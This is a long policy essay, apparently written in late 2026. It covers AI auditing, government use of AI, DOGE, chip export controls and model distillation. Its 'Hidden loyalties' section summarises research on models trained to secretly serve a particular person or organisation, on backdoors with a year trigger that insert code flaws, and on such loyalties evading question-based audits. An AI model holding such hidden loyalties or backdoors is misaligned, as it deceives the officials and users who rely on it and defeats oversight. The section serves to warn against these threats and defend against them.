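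The California framework resembles Ball's plan in some respects. It is voluntary, and it requires verifiers to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author. Fathom, an organisation with which Ball was affiliated, helped to bring it about as the bill's official source, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). But a state agency will supervise the verifiers, whereas Ball wanted a federal one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the auditor register does not have to exist until 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers.

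The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing, Xinhua reports. OpenAI supported both bills, but its support does not prove that the rules are cheap for everyone, because a large company can afford several sets of auditors and may benefit if smaller rivals cannot. Congress could replace these state laws with a single federal one, as its June discussion draft would do temporarily.

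### What verification would cost

Ball estimates that auditors' fees average less than 0.10 per cent of a public company's revenue. He had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calculate the figure from Securities and Exchange Commission data, then roughly checked it against search results. At that rate, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay less than $20 million a year, which could fund a sizeable team at negligible cost to the developer.

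The same rate produces only $500,000 for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the point at which SB 53 begins to treat a company as large. That might pay for one senior AI researcher. A smaller company has fewer models to check, but the work does not shrink in proportion to revenue, because testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes much the same effort whoever built it. If a competent review cost $5 million, it would take 0.025 per cent of the larger company's revenue and 1 per cent of the smaller one's. A new laboratory with no sales would have to pay for the review with investors' money.

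Ball acknowledges this danger and wants verification to be cheap enough for new companies. He expects verifiers to automate much of their work, so they may have to rely on a model made by the developer they are checking or by one of its competitors. If that model shares a weakness with the one under review, the verifier could miss the problem it was hired to find. A government could instead subsidize verification for small developers, which would cost little because very few companies train frontier models.

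### Keeping the verifier honest

A developer that chooses its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Accounting has the same problem, and the profession's record is worse than Ball's praise suggests. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The system Ball admires relies on public inspectors as well as private firms, partly because the firms had not supervised themselves well enough.

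AI verifiers would be easier to influence than accountants because they would have so few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but a verifier with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would help, since the insurer wants an accurate assessment. Paying verifiers from a common fund would also help. New York will make large developers share the cost of its oversight office from January 2027, and a state could fund verifiers the same way and assign them to companies, so that no developer could dismiss its own.

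The experts also come from a small group who move between the same employers. By the time *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) came out in November 2026, one author had moved to Anthropic and another to the California emergency office that receives developers' reports. Ball, their adviser, had gone to OpenAI. A verifier who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, though these moves do not show that anyone was biased. Waiting periods between jobs would reduce the problem but make it harder to recruit people who understand the models.

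Ball also fears that verification will turn into box-ticking. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A verifier can easily confirm that the test took place, the right manager signed the result and the company published a summary, but will find it much harder to tell whether the test was good enough to reveal what the model can do. A company worried about its audit may also start making promises that are easy to document, even if harder ones would protect people better. Ziosi and the Carnegie authors write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, so a verifier hired today would often have no settled method to apply.

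### A warning that nobody has to obey

Suppose a company's framework limits access to a dangerous model's weights to 50 employees, and a verifier finds that 400 have access. The company has broken its framework, so California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, which is less than half an hour of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

If the framework had promised only "appropriate" limits on access, the verifier might think 400 people far too many, but the company would not clearly have broken the law. The company could also replace a precise promise with a vague one and publish its reasons. If the verifier found that the model was dangerous, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let an official stop the company from using or releasing it.

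After a bad report, the insurer might still cancel the policy, customers might leave, and people harmed later would find it easier to show in court that the company had known about the danger. These pressures work best when the report is public. They also take time, and a dangerous release might do its damage in days.

Ball would be wary of letting officials block models because he doubts they can judge which risks are acceptable. That objection is weaker once an independent expert has examined a model and found a specific danger, because the official no longer has to guess. His other worries remain, above all that officials would stretch the power to serve interest groups. A legislature could limit such abuse by letting a court delay a release for a fixed time, and only after a verifier had reported a specific threat. Officials would not need to write a general safety standard, but the company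 could not simply ignore the warning.

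## Rebuilding state capacity and putting AI to work in government

Even a light system of disclosure and private verification needs some officials who understand AI, but Hammond wants far more than that. If people with AI tools send agencies more claims, appeals and applications than they can handle, a smaller government with the same procedures will only fail sooner. In his December testimony to a House subcommittee, *White House Policy on AI* (2023), he said that AI and public institutions were in an arms race. He asked whether the Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new types of drug a year, could cope with 500, 5,000 or 50,000, and thought it clearly could not, at least as it works now. He therefore wanted Congress to weigh the risks of using AI in government against the risk of adopting it too slowly, which he considered greater.

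Hammond recalled in *DOGEmaxing* (2025) that he had reached a similar programme years earlier for libertarian reasons. When he moved to Washington in 2015, his free-market friends wanted to "starve the beast" by cutting taxes until the government had to shrink. Hammond thought this could make government bigger, because voters go on demanding services, borrowing makes those services feel cheap, and badly run agencies need more money and rules to make up for their failures. He proposed using software to run the core services well first, which would make room for private providers to take over some of them later.

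In 2015, he saw a capable state as a step towards a smaller one. By 2023, he was telling Congress that the goal was not to downsize the bureaucracy "per se" but to free its staff for more valuable work. Both aims begin with the same repairs but imply different plans for an agency once it works well.

### Civil service, procurement, procedure and structure

In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, on his site Second Best, Hammond writes that the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies need "firmware-level" reform, meaning changes to the rules underneath every government programme. He adds that Congress would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt.

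The federal government hires slowly, pays technical staff less than companies do and offers them few promotions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank report based partly on interviews with technologists at eight agencies, found that only about 1,600 of the 56,000 technical jobs advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Hammond asked Congress to demand a survey of which federal jobs AI could change most and which laws would have to change with them. He also wanted money for training and new technology.

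Hammond's example was a division of the Federal Trade Commission in which about 30 lawyers police competition across American health care. They read tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the most suspicious ones for the lawyers to check, and Hammond was sure that the law firms on the other side already worked this way. The example is a good argument for giving lawyers better tools, but the testimony contains little about hiring, pay or dismissal, the usual subjects of civil service reform.

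Hammond was more specific about procurement. Cloud software generally needs a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before agencies can use it. Each agency must also issue its own authorisation and follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation when buying the software. Hammond wanted a single government-wide approval, modelled on FedRAMP, for the most common AI services, so that each agency's chief AI officer could concentrate on unusual systems.

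FedRAMP now looks like a poor model. Brookings reports that when the White House asked which rules were holding back AI, respondents named FedRAMP because it requires suppliers to submit one large package of evidence at the start, while AI products keep changing. The agencies' own authorisations have the same weakness, since a major change usually triggers a new assessment. The government is testing a faster version, FedRAMP 20x. Hammond's idea of approving a product once for everyone still makes sense, but someone has to keep checking the product afterwards.

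In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that officials should be free to experiment without asking permission. He compared this to a university that waits to see where students walk before it lays the paths. He also warned against large projects that commit the government to a technology a few years too early, and preferred that the government follow closely behind the private sector.

Administrative procedure causes another kind of delay. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to survey the public may need to take public comment and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a process that can take six to nine months. Developers often improve AI services by asking users what went wrong, and in nine months they may have replaced the model. Hammond worries most about new procedures written for AI. In the theses he argued that the Biden administration's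 directive on AI in government "tangibly raises the risk of systemic government failure". He also thinks that changing some older procedures would require new laws. For example, an AI assistant would not let drug regulators skip clinical trials that the statute requires.

Hammond illustrates the problem of agency structure with the Department of Health and Human Services. A friend of his became its chief information officer in 2025 and found 17 or 19 subordinate chief information officers, and file systems so different that staff in one part of the department could not share a file with another. An AI agent would run into the same obstacle. Hammond thinks such problems persist because nobody inside government has the power to reorganise it, and he compares the changes he wants to those made under Lincoln and Roosevelt. This is the riskiest part of his programme, because a president with enough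 power to reorganise government this way may also be able to remove checks on that power.

### The Estonian model

Hammond's model for an AI-era state is Estonia, which he calls a "government-as-API" in the interview that Forethought summarises. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. From 1999 onwards, according to Margetts and Naumann (2017), in *Government as a Platform*, Estonia built a system of official registers, a data exchange called X-Road that lets agencies use one another's records, and a digital identity for residents. The HKS Student Policy Review describes the basic requirement as a set of authoritative databases and shared applications on which other agencies, charities and companies can build. By 2017 Estonians could do almost all their official business online apart from transfers of physical property,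 such as buying a house, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Statecraft's *What Can We Learn From Estonia?*

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. In a paper system, she fills in a form and encloses proof of identity, her payslips and a letter from her employer. A clerk types in the details, writes to the tax office to confirm her earnings and to the employer to confirm when she left, then waits for the replies. If a payslip is missing, the clerk sends the form back.

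On a platform like Estonia's, the woman signs in with her digital identity and applies for the benefit. She doesn't have to supply information the state already holds. The agency's software requests her address from the population register, her wages from the tax register and her last working day from the employment register. Each register checks that the agency is allowed to see the information, records the request and returns only that item. The software then calculates the payment, or passes the case to an official if the records conflict.

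An AI agent could make the same claim for her. This would strain the agency much less than AI-written letters now strain German courts, because a request with fields for a date and an amount has no room for 4,000 pages of argument, though appeals would still need argument.

The platform also spreads mistakes. If each of the three registers is correct for 98 per cent of people, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be correct for only about 94 per cent of claimants. In a country with 100,000 claims a year, about 5,900 would contain an error. The Tony Blair Institute accordingly puts data quality and legal clarity among the foundations a government needs before AI can transform it. It also distinguishes transforming a government from digitalising it. An agency that only puts the old form on a website still relies on the clerk and the letters, and claimants still have to wait.

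Estonia's model would be harder to build in the United States. Estonia has fewer than two million residents and a single national identity system, while American states run many benefits themselves. The Privacy Act of 1974 also limits which federal officials may see personal records. Congress would have to decide what information each agency may request before software could provide it.

### What agencies have done since the AI Action Plan

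The July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Ball helped write, told agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them, as far as practicable. It also proposed a shared system for buying AI and a scheme for lending specialists between agencies.

Government purchasing has changed the most. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some departments have since given such models to all their staff, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note in FAI's newsletter. An overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation was getting good early reviews at the end of 2025, according to WTOP's *DOGE in review*, although formal rulemaking had not begun.

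The administration has had less success building a permanent technical staff. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The administration also created the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in people from industry for two years, but these specialists may build good systems and leave before agencies have learned to maintain them.

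OMB's inventory lists 3,611 federal uses of AI in 2025, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings calculates growth of 69 per cent from a higher 2024 total, which its other percentages imply was about 2,100. Only 1,818 of the 2025 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, "and also NASA", which had greatly enlarged its list.

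The inventory is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and lets other agencies leave many ordinary commercial products off the detailed list. The total might therefore include a trial with five users but omit a chatbot that a department gave to 50,000 people.

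Surveys of workers count against Hammond's claim that government lags far behind business. Gallup found that public-sector employees' use of AI has stayed fairly close to that of private-sector employees, especially in 2025, even though under 0.3 per cent of public-sector job advertisements relate to AI. Hammond could fairly reply that a clerk who uses a chatbot still works in an unreformed agency, but then the lag is in the agency's procedures, which buying more AI will not fix.

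### The Department of Government Efficiency

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Elon Musk, who led it for its first four months, had promised $2 trillion in savings, according to the Washington Examiner's *What DOGE's failure says about Trump's second term*. Eight days later, Hammond wrote that his own 2015 strategy for disrupting bureaucracy finally seemed to be "coming to fruition". He thought serious reform needed a body outside the ordinary politics that protects existing arrangements.

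The federal workforce then shrank by about 250,000 people through firings and resignations, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many recently hired AI specialists were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. The government closed 18F, a team that built digital services for agencies, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into DOGE's base. It also stopped a project to let people file taxes directly with the government. Several courts found that people working for DOGE had obtained private records without showing a legitimate need for them. Brookings also argues that employees who might have welcomed AI came to see it as a threat to their jobs, which gave them a reason to obstruct it.

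By mid-2025 Hammond was calling DOGE a "huge mixed bag". He told the Center for Humane Technology that it had targeted USAID, the foreign aid agency, because the president had ordered a pause in foreign aid, and that DOGE's task was to use information technology to restore presidential control of the bureaucracy. He believed reporters had missed useful modernisation behind the scenes, such as his friend's work on the file systems. He still thought something like DOGE had been necessary.

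Little evidence supports the favourable half of that verdict. The file-system story came from a friend and described a repair that had not yet been made. He had originally hoped for a body free of political constraints, but in the rest of his account he describes one that carried out a president's political programme.

Later judgements of DOGE were harsher. It closed more than eight months before its charter expired, and Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, said in WTOP's *'An absolute farce'* that it had saved nothing and done real harm. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, found few successful examples of automation but still saw a better future for AI under a different administration. In *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, Moynihan recounts how DOGE dismissed a staff member, Lavingia, shortly after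 he said in an interview that the government worked better than he had expected.

None of this is strong evidence against the firmware reforms, because DOGE hardly tried them. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* distinguishes DOGE from efforts by reformers on the left and centre-right to make the bureaucracy more effective. A speaker in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation* said many civil servants had wanted someone to cut the rules that kept them from serving the public, "and we didn't get it". DOGE is stronger evidence against Hammond's chosen approach, in which a president's own team overcomes the resistance.

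### Whether cuts and capacity conflict

A Carnegie Endowment paper by Lewis casts doubt on the idea that the federal government has many underworked employees whose loss would do less harm. The government does about five times as much as it did in 1960 with only modestly more employees, by paying contractors and grantees. Contractors were also involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, so agencies need employees who can tell whether a contractor's system works.

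Hammond said in 2025 that AI agents could one day replace hundreds of thousands of federal workers. Whether such cuts damage an agency depends largely on when they happen. Imagine an office where 100 people each decide ten claims a day, just enough to keep up with 1,000 new ones. A new AI tool will double their output, but it takes a year to install and ties up 20 of them in testing. If nobody leaves, the other 80 decide 800 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 200. If the office dismisses 40 people at the start, only 40 are left to decide claims, and the backlog grows three times as fast, by 600 a day or 150,000 over a working year. Once the tool works, 50 people can handle the normal flow, so the office could end up with half its original staff in either case.

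### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

FAI also wants more expertise in the part of government that examines AI companies. Ball gave a good reason after leaving the White House, when he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that working there had not taught him "tremendously more" about what happens inside frontier labs than an outsider would know.

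The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and works with developers on standards. It has no general power to stop a release. Daniel King of FAI has argued for more funding for the office. Drayson reported that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft released in June 2026, included $100 million for CAISI, in line with King's recommendations.

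The $100 million would be a large sum for CAISI, which received a one-off $10 million from a federal technology fund when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Winter and Bullock estimate that its British counterpart has about ten times its budget. If so, $100 million might bring the two roughly level. But a discussion draft provides no money, and CAISI would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

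### How automated decisions go wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced wrong decisions from records that were often correct. The tax office had records of people's annual income, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The software spread annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch as a possible debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits. The scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people before the government accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

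Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so lawyers could eventually show what was wrong with it. Reconstructing why a language model refused a benefit may be much harder. OMB therefore requires agencies to describe their testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for an important decision. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information.

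The safeguards may exist despite the missing paperwork, but the public cannot tell whether they do. The missing paperwork also complicates Hammond's complaint that oversight slows adoption, because these agencies went ahead without completing their reports. The requirements may still have discouraged other projects, which would not appear in the inventory.

### Hidden loyalties

Dillingham and colleagues at FAI warn that someone could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or organisation. Ordinary testing could miss this "secret loyalty", which they distinguish from a backdoor, where a model misbehaves only when a specific trigger appears. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, auditors looked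 for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Those with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not.

A secretly loyal model in government might leave evidence against its favoured official out of an intelligence summary, or list that official's preferred policy first whenever staff asked for options. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train such loyalties into openly available models in ways that evade question-and-answer audits. It also reports that one widely used frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

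CAISI and the security agencies have good reason to check AI models for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but Dillingham and colleagues think they have much less reason to check for loyalty to the administration they work for. The executive branch also awards government contracts, licenses chip exports and brings antitrust cases, so a company might bias its model to please officials without being asked. The researchers want Congress to create its own evaluator. The version of the article on FAI's website, *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, suggests the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Companies might welcome this, since they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty built in that the evaluator would find it.

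Until Congress acts, the researchers want independent groups to start testing the commercial models that officials use. Those groups could usually only question the models, the method that failed in the experiment the researchers cite. They might catch a crude political bias but would probably miss a carefully hidden loyalty. An official evaluator would need a legal right to see the models' weights and training data, which companies guard closely.

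The warning also limits how far Hammond's call for free experimentation can go. Hammond himself listed untested agents on government systems as a risk in November 2026. He could let staff try drafting tools freely and require tests only for agents that can act, but Dillingham and colleagues point out that drafting tools also influence decisions. Agencies could compare answers to the same question from several developers' models, which might expose a loyalty planted in one model, but not a bias that every developer had adopted to please the same administration.

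## National security and the cases where these writers want state intervention

American conservatives have usually accepted a strong state on national security, even when they wanted a small one elsewhere. A model that secretly serves a foreign government is a matter for the security agencies, and people who expect AGI treat far more as a security matter, including processors, model weights and the power supply for data centres. They expect AI to decide which country is strongest, so they see an Nvidia processor as more like enriched uranium than an ordinary product. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology are more likely to think that a ban on exporting the processor just helps foreign competitors. Hammond and Ball expect AGI, and therefore support controls that a deregulator who expected little from AI would probably oppose.

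### The machines that make the chips

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to Chinese chipmakers. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that this decision was wise but left large gaps. The Dutch still let certain Chinese companies buy some older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, to make ordinary chips. Ball said the buyers stockpile these machines or move them to more advanced production, and that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on them.

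American toolmakers such as Applied Materials face tighter limits. They mostly cannot sell to Chinese chipmakers, but Tokyo Electron, a Japanese competitor, can sell tools that do the same job, so American companies lose the revenue and China still gets the equipment.

In April 2026 Daniel King and Hammond backed a bill to close these gaps, the MATCH Act, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control*. The bill has three main parts. The first bans sales of the most important tools to a whole country instead of to listed companies, because a listed chipmaker can buy through an unlisted front company. The second restricts sales and servicing to every factory belonging to five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It covers servicing because such precise machines stop working without maintenance. The third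 gives allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they refuse, the Commerce Department must apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with it.

King and Hammond think the deadline makes the threat to allies credible, but it also gives Chinese companies time to stock up. They complain that allied controls came 9 to 11 months after the American ones of October 2022. Yet the bill allows a 90-day extension if talks are going well, so the new gap could last 240 days, or about eight months. The allies will also pay much of the cost. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

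### Selling advanced chips to China

Hammond has also campaigned against selling China the chips themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. Hammond and the conservative economic writer Oren Cass signed a protest, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*. When the administration began considering sales of the much stronger H200, Hammond called the idea a "world-historic mistake" in The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision*. President Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government, according to *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, from the Office of Rep. Amo.

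David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the main case for selling chips to China. He would not sell it the best ones, but he thought older ones could take customers from Huawei, which would otherwise dominate the Chinese market and use it as a base for winning the rest of the world. He also said America needs Chinese rare earths, so it has to offer something in return. He made a deregulatory argument as well, saying that Washington's bureaucracies wanted companies to ask permission to do business and that this would kill American competitiveness.

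Nvidia's software gives his argument some force. Engineers have built on its CUDA platform for nearly two decades, and Just Security says that a company with CUDA expertise tends to keep buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang has an obvious financial interest, since he has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. But Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes a similar argument in Bolt's *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing* (2026). ITIF, a think tank that studies innovation policy, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the restrictions have sped up China's rise.

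Hammond bases his case on computing power. He told The Daily Wire that China was building energy supply much faster than the United States, so only export controls kept China from leaping ahead. He said that lifting them entirely would cut America's computing advantage from nearly 30 times to 4 times. In the April article, he and King gave America about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five. The ratios of 30 and five are consistent only if they measure different things, perhaps the chips made in one year and all the chips in use. Hammond's estimate of a fall to four times also assumes the end of all controls, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of H200 sales alone.

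Ball has been more cautious about controls on chips than about controls on the machines that make them. He told the subcommittee that the wisdom of the chip controls was in dispute and was not his subject. He also warned that they could cause Nvidia and AMD to lose the worldwide community of developers that their lead depends on, which is close to Sacks's point.

### What happened to the H200

Sacks had doubts within days of the approval. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Seven months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent on a case-by-case basis. James (2026) reports in *H200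 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then picked up. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its Hopper products, which include the H200, in its third quarter. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 chips. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

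This record weakens Sacks's argument more than Hammond's. The plan to make China dependent works only if Chinese companies can choose Nvidia over Huawei. Their government can let in as many foreign chips as its AI laboratories need and reserve the rest of the market for domestic producers, so China gets the computing power without the dependence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chips whatever America sold it, and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Hammond's prediction of a historic mistake has not been tested much either, because large sales lasted only a few months.

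The controls have also failed to keep all restricted chips from Chinese companies. In August 2026, Hammond and the policy groups American Compass and Heritage Action signed a second letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). It cites reports that a Chinese company trained the model Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. The signatories want stricter enforcement in response. The reports are also evidence that America's share of legal chip sales overstates its real advantage. Nobody has measured how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the controls' most important effect is unknown.

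Equipment controls are easier to defend than chip controls because they address part of Sacks's objection. Banning chip sales creates more demand for Huawei's products, but Huawei can meet that demand only if it has the machines to make them. King and Hammond report that Huawei is making 750,000 of its newest chips this year, less than 1 per cent of American-designed production after adjusting for quality. If that figure is right, China is still far from replacing Nvidia, and how long that takes will depend largely on its access to chipmaking machines.

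### The rules in December 2026

The United States still bars sales of the most advanced chips, including Blackwell, to China, and allows the H200 only under licence. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Overseas data centres must now identify their customers from countries such as China and Russia, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need further licences, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

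The new rule came out of a dispute inside the administration. Although the Commerce Department runs export controls, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had publicly accused the commerce secretary of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China (Schifrin, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026).

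Congress may soon put stricter export controls into the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes his approval as the last one the package needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. Negotiators have weakened the servicing provision of the third measure, the MATCH Act. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China, but King and Hammond had wanted much tighter limits.

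The right remains divided over the package. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should leave out the chip measures. As of 5 December, Congress has not passed the bill.

### Copying American models

A laboratory short of chips can save computing power by distillation. It sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The laboratory doesn't have to steal the stronger model's weights, and the new model may lack the original's safeguards. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher China policy, calls distillation a way around the chip controls.

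The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on which King gave technical advice, would have the government investigate these campaigns and publish a list of the organisations behind them. Officials could then impose sanctions on those organisations or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. The next day the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill would cost about $35 million up to 2031 if Congress provides the money, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

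The bill would also be hard to enforce well. A researcher who sends a model 100,000 questions to test it for bias can look much like someone copying it, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) proposes changes to keep the bill from discouraging legitimate research. The sanctions may also deter little, since a Chinese laboratory that already cannot buy the best American chips has less to lose. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends that the White House address the link between distillation and access to chips, which would at least connect the two policies.

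### Compulsory reports to the government

Hammond also accepts using security law domestically. In his 2024 theses, he called it appropriate to use the Defense Production Act to make frontier developers disclose information. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on the largest training runs, including test results and how they protect model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

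Hammond was asking for reports from only a handful of companies. But the act was a strange choice for someone worried about overreach, because it also lets a president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other customers. Anyone who accepts it as a basis for reporting has to trust later presidents not to go much further. A new statute that covered only reports would take longer to pass but would be safer.

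### Hammond's Manhattan Project

Hammond proposed his most ambitious intervention in May 2023, first in Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies into a joint project and make them cooperate on safety. The project would build secure data centres disconnected from outside networks, give academic researchers access to large models and train models for government use.

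He sorted AI research into three tiers, borrowing the idea from biology laboratories. Green work, which covered almost all existing products, could continue freely. Companies doing orange work, such as building a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. Red work, the riskiest, could happen only in government data centres.

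Hammond, who did not want to slow AI down, wanted the state to train models years before companies could afford to, so that any dangerous behaviour would appear under controlled conditions. If controlling AI proved extremely difficult, the project would either produce evidence for shutting everything down or, he conceded, come too late to matter. He expected the project to cost several billion dollars, when GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train.

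The proposal also covered research that companies have little reason to fund. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in its old model GPT-2, but the explanations accounted for at least 80 per cent of a neuron's behaviour for only about 1,000 of them. A company that built a less efficient model because it was easier to understand would pay the whole cost, while its competitors would also benefit from what it learned. This standard reason for public funding doesn't depend on a rivalry with China.

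The government never adopted the plan, and the companies soon trained models far stronger than GPT-4. A few billion dollars would no longer put the state years ahead of them. By 2024 Hammond was asking much less of developers, mainly safety tests and disclosures.

### Robots, electricity and skilled workers

FAI wants public support for the physical side of AI. Drayson describes a project on "physical intelligence" that aims to keep the design and manufacture of robots in the United States and allied countries, partly through an industrial strategy. In a paper for the project, Amelia Michael and Emerson Alden found that the United States is not competitive in making industrial robots but Japan and Europe are, and that most components are available outside China. This makes a strategy based on allies more realistic than one based on American factories alone.

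King wants federal money and more trained workers for data centres. A House committee report took up his recommendation on training, encouraging but not ordering the Labor Department to give priority to training electricians and other skilled workers for data centres and the power stations that supply them.

Ball's worry about interest groups also applies to industrial strategy, since robot manufacturers would have good reason to lobby for subsidies. Paying for training is less risky in this respect, because an electrician can use the training elsewhere if AI companies build less than they expect.

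### A wide lead and nuclear deterrence

Most of these measures would widen or protect America's lead. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a wide lead can itself be dangerous. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. While both sides have it, neither can easily impose its wishes on the other, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

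To attack first and escape retaliation, a country would have to stop the enemy from launching as soon as its sensors detected the attack, find and sink every missile submarine, destroy the mobile launchers and silos, and defend against any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the moral taboo against killing tens of millions of people. Pimpale argues that no law of physics rules out such an attack, and that cost has been the main obstacle.

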